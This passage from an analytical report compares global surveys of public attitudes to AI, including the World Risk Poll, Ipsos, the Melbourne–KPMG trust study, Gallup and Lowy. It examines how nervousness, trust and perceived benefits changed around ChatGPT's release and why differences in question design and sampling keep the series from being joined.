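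The Foundation cautioned that this left "room for a range of interpretations". In the cognitive interviews, many respondents thought that a "self-driving vehicle" was one they would drive themselves, and people with little education also found the AI item difficult. In Eastern Africa, 55% of people had primary schooling or less in 2021, and only 29% had used the internet in the past month. People without a settled idea of AI are probably the most easily swayed by a few added words or an unsettling question beforehand. This makes Eastern Africa, where answers changed most, one of the regions where it is hardest to know what people were worried about.

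## What is known about opinion after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the Poll's 2021 wave, and the 2023 wave had no AI question, so evidence on later opinion has to come from other surveys. In the longest international series that spans the release, people became much more nervous about AI between late 2021 and mid-2023, but the share who thought its benefits exceed its drawbacks also rose slightly. Opinion has changed little worldwide since then, although Americans and Australians have recently become more negative.

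### What the 2023 wave can still show

The 2023 wave came closest to AI in an open question about the greatest risk to people's safety in daily life, which had a category for internet and technology risks. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2024 Report* (2024) charts the categories that at least 3% of adults named. Road accidents lead with 16%, followed by crime and violence with 13% and personal health with 11%. The technology category is not in the chart, so presumably fewer than 3% of people named such a risk, unless the Foundation counted those answers under "other".

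We can learn almost nothing about attitudes to AI from the tiny share of people who named technology as their greatest daily risk. The category covers far more than AI, and the question doesn't ask about benefits. It also asks for only the greatest risk, so someone who worries about AI but worries more about traffic is counted only under traffic. For example, only 6% of people named climate change or severe weather as their greatest daily risk, but 72% said they felt "very" or "somewhat" threatened by climate change when Gallup asked about the next 20 years. The help/harm question also covered the next 20 years, so almost any level of worry about AI is compatible with a tiny share naming technology as their greatest daily risk.

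Even if Gallup had repeated the help/harm question in 2023, the way it surveyed China would have made the global trend hard to interpret. In 2023 and 2025, people in China filled in the survey themselves online. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, they came from opt-in commercial panels, whereas Gallup draws random samples in almost every other country. Gallup set quotas for age, gender, region and education, but these can't guarantee that volunteers think like people who never join a panel.

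If the new panel had shifted China's answers by ten points, the global figure would have moved by two points, twice the fall in global optimism between 2019 and 2021. The shift would probably have been towards optimism, since people with internet access were more hopeful about AI in 2021. In 2023 the Foundation also stopped limiting its published trends to the common countries, which would have added to the apparent change.

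### More nervous, but more convinced of the benefits

The market research company Ipsos first ran its survey of attitudes to AI in November and December 2021, while the Poll's 2021 wave was still under way in some countries. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers 19,504 online adults aged 16 to 74 in 28 countries. The questionnaire defined AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". It then asked how far people agreed with several statements, including these two:

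- "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks."
- "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous."

Ipsos surveyed 22,816 adults in 31 countries for the second edition, *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023), in May and June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. Interviews were online everywhere except India, where most were face to face. The table gives the average share of people who agreed in each edition, with every country counting equally.

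| Ipsos edition | More benefits than drawbacks | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (interviews in late 2021) | 52% | 39% | No figure |
| 2023 | 54% | 52% | 54% |
| 2024 | 55% | 50% | 53% |
| 2025 | 56% | 53% | 52% |

Ipsos found that nervousness rose by an average of 12 points across the 24 countries included in both of the first two editions of its survey, so changes to the list of countries don't explain the jump.

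In the 25 countries that appear in the country tables of both the first edition and Ipsos (2025), average nervousness rose from 40% to 52%. Nervousness rose in every country except South Africa, where it fell from 52% to 47%, a change small enough to be chance in samples of about 500. The largest rises were in Chile (36% to 60%) and Hungary (31% to 55%).

In the same 25 countries, the average share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose from 50% to 54%. The share rose in 19 countries and fell in four. Germany had the largest increase, from 37% to 49%. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a yearly review from a Stanford University institute, reports a similar pattern in the earlier data, with the share rising in 18 of the 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed for both its 2022 and 2024 editions.

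Nervousness about AI and belief in its benefits can grow together. In Ipsos's surveys, the share of Australians who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who were nervous about it rose from 51% to 67%. The World Risk Poll would have asked them to choose between "mostly help" and "mostly harm", and the Ipsos results don't show which answer they would have given.

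Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives somewhat different averages for 2025: 59% for more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024, and 52% for nervousness. A footnote says that it used data for China that may be missing from Ipsos's own reports. But one extra country can't raise an average of 30 countries by three points. Even if everyone in the Chinese sample had agreed, the new average would be:

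(30 × 56% + 100%) ÷ 31 = 57.4%

The 59% must have some other explanation, such as a different way of averaging or a mistake. In the 30 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2024 and 2025, the average rose only from 54% to 56%. Nervousness also rose by about two points that year, returning to roughly its 2023 level.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the newest edition, covers 32 countries. It reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common, often in the same people, and that attitudes "haven't shifted much" since the sudden change between the 2022 and 2023 editions.

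### Lower trust in 17 countries

A study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG has a better-timed starting point, because it first surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The researchers surveyed those countries again two years later as part of a larger study of 47 countries. The university's announcement, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, reports that people in the 17 countries had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it, even as more of them used it. It gives only the direction of these changes, so their size can't be compared with the 12-point rise that Ipsos found.

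The larger study surveyed 48,340 people online between November 2024 and January 2025 and found that 46% were willing to trust AI. The share was about three in five in emerging economies and two in five in advanced economies. According to Stanford HAI, the trust questions asked whether people rely on AI's output when making decisions and whether they are comfortable giving AI tools the information the tools need. Someone could answer no to both and still expect AI to help their country over 20 years.

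The Melbourne and Ipsos studies both found that worry about AI grew. The Melbourne study also found that trust fell, while the Ipsos study found that belief in AI's benefits rose slightly. These findings are compatible, because a person can find a chatbot useful and still not rely on what it says.

### Recent declines in the United States and Australia

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports these results:

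| Share answering "more harm than good" | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 40% | Not given | 31% | 39% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

In 2026, 52% of Americans chose equal amounts of good and harm, and 9% chose more good than harm. The trend depends heavily on the starting year. Americans were clearly more negative in 2026 than in 2025, but no more negative than in 2023.

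Among young adults, by contrast, the share rose by 17 points over the three years. If about a fifth of American adults are under 30, the share among everyone older must have fallen from about 43% to 37%. Young Americans went from being less negative than older Americans to being more negative. This age gap is unusual internationally. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that in most of them people aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to be mainly concerned.

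The US results also weaken the suggestion from Lloyd's Register Foundation that familiarity builds confidence. The share of Americans who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Gallup found that young adults became much more negative about AI during that period. Poushter and colleagues did find more excitement among people who had heard a lot about AI. In South Korea, for example, 39% of people who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But this may be because people who already like AI pay more attention to it.

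Opinion worsened more in Australia. The Lowy Institute asked Australians whether AI's potential benefits or risks to society were greater (*Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The share choosing the risks rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from 45% to 34%. The trend was similar across age, education and income groups.

Ipsos, by contrast, found that the share of Australians who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 44% in 2024 to 47% in 2025. The two surveys could both be right, because the Lowy Institute gives no figure for 2025, so the whole decline it found might have come after the Ipsos interviews in March and April that year. That timing would fit the American figures, since Gallup and Ipsos both found Americans becoming more positive from 2023 to 2025, before the decline in 2026. Alternatively, Australians might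 be becoming more positive about AI products while worrying more about AI's effect on society.

### Why these results can't extend the Poll's series

The Poll's figures for 2019 and 2021 should not be extended with another survey's figures for later years, because each survey asked people to judge something different.

| Survey | What people judged | Answers offered | Time horizon | Respondents |
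|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | Whether AI will help or harm people in their country | Mostly help, mostly harm, no opinion | Next 20 years | Random samples in 121 countries in 2021 |
| Ipsos | Separate statements about AI products and services | Degrees of agreement | The present | Mostly online samples in about 30 countries |
| University of Melbourne | Their trust in AI and worry about it | Varied by question | The present | Online samples in 47 countries |
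| Poushter and colleagues | AI's growing use in daily life | More concerned, more excited, equally both | The present | Adults in 25 countries |
| Gallup | Whether AI does harm or good | More harm, more good, equal amounts | The present | US adults |
| Lowy Institute | Potential risks and benefits to society | Risks greater, benefits greater | None stated | Australians |

The results depend heavily on which answers a survey offers. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and a median of 42% did so across 25 countries, while 34% were more concerned and 16% more excited. More than half of Americans chose the equivalent answer in Gallup's survey. Lowy offered no middle answer, which must have led some undecided Australians to choose a side. The Poll didn't offer "equally" either, and only 2% of people volunteered "neither" in 2021.

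The Poll and Ipsos were both collecting answers around late 2021, but they did not find roughly the same countries to be optimistic, which suggests that they measured different things. Japan, Sweden and Germany were among the ten most optimistic countries in the Poll. In the Ipsos survey, 42%, 40% and 37% of people in those countries saw more benefits than drawbacks, well below the average of 52%. Latin America had a net score of −4 in the Poll, but between 55% and 70% of people in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru saw more benefits than drawbacks in the Ipsos survey.

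Sampling probably explains part of the gap in Latin America. Ipsos warns that its respondents in Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. It considers its samples in Japan, Sweden and Germany representative of adults under 75, so the questions more likely explain the gap there.

Another possibility is that people in some countries agree more readily with any statement a pollster gives them. Japan was below average for both benefits and nervousness, while India and Saudi Arabia were above average for both. Whatever the reason, anyone who extended the Poll's results with later Ipsos figures would be treating these differences as changes in opinion.

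Online surveys also miss people without internet access, who were less hopeful in the Poll and much more likely to answer "don't know". Poushter and colleagues found a similar pattern among internet users. In Greece, 52% of those who were online less often were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. In several countries, the less frequent users were also less likely to answer. Online samples therefore probably overstate optimism and understate how many people have no opinion.

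This bias affects comparisons over time less than it affects a single year's figure, as long as a survey leaves out much the same people each time. The bias matters most in poorer countries. For example, Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne study's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Neither that study nor the 2025 Ipsos survey included any country in Eastern Africa, where the Poll had found its largest increase in worry.

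### Did ChatGPT cause the change?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) describes the rise in nervousness as a shift in sentiment "following the release of ChatGPT", and Ipsos makes the same connection. The timing fits, but ChatGPT came out nearly a year into the 18 months between the first two Ipsos surveys, so some of the rise might have happened before its release.

The Melbourne study's first survey took place just before ChatGPT's release, so the growth in worry it found must have come afterwards, though possibly as late as 2024. Ipsos found that nervousness had already risen by June 2023. If both studies measured the same change, most of it happened in the seven months after the release. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies asked different questions in different sets of countries.

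A general rise in anxiety could also have contributed. Lloyd's Register Foundation found that people were more worried in 2023 than in 2021 about all the everyday risks in the Poll. But these increases seem too small to explain much of a 12-point jump. Worry about mental health, which had grown the most since 2019, rose by only three points between 2021 and 2023.

The Poll's regional results for 2019 and 2021 suggest that opinion about AI can swing widely without a new product like ChatGPT. Unlike those swings, the later rise in nervousness occurred nearly everywhere Ipsos surveyed. This suggests a worldwide cause, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate.

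If ChatGPT was the cause, most people were probably reacting to what they had heard about AI more than to their own experience of it. In 2023, Ipsos found that 49% of people thought AI products had significantly changed their daily lives in the previous three to five years, about the same share as in late 2021. The share who expected such changes in the next three to five years rose from 60% to 66%. People may also have had different products in mind by 2023, so some of the rise may reflect a new idea of what AI is.

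Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so the release alone can't explain the change. Concern about jobs is one possible reason. Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade rose from 73% to 79% in that year. Among adults under 30, whose overall view of AI worsened the most, it rose from 62% to 75%. Expectations about jobs and overall views of AI worsened together, but the survey doesn't establish that one caused the other.
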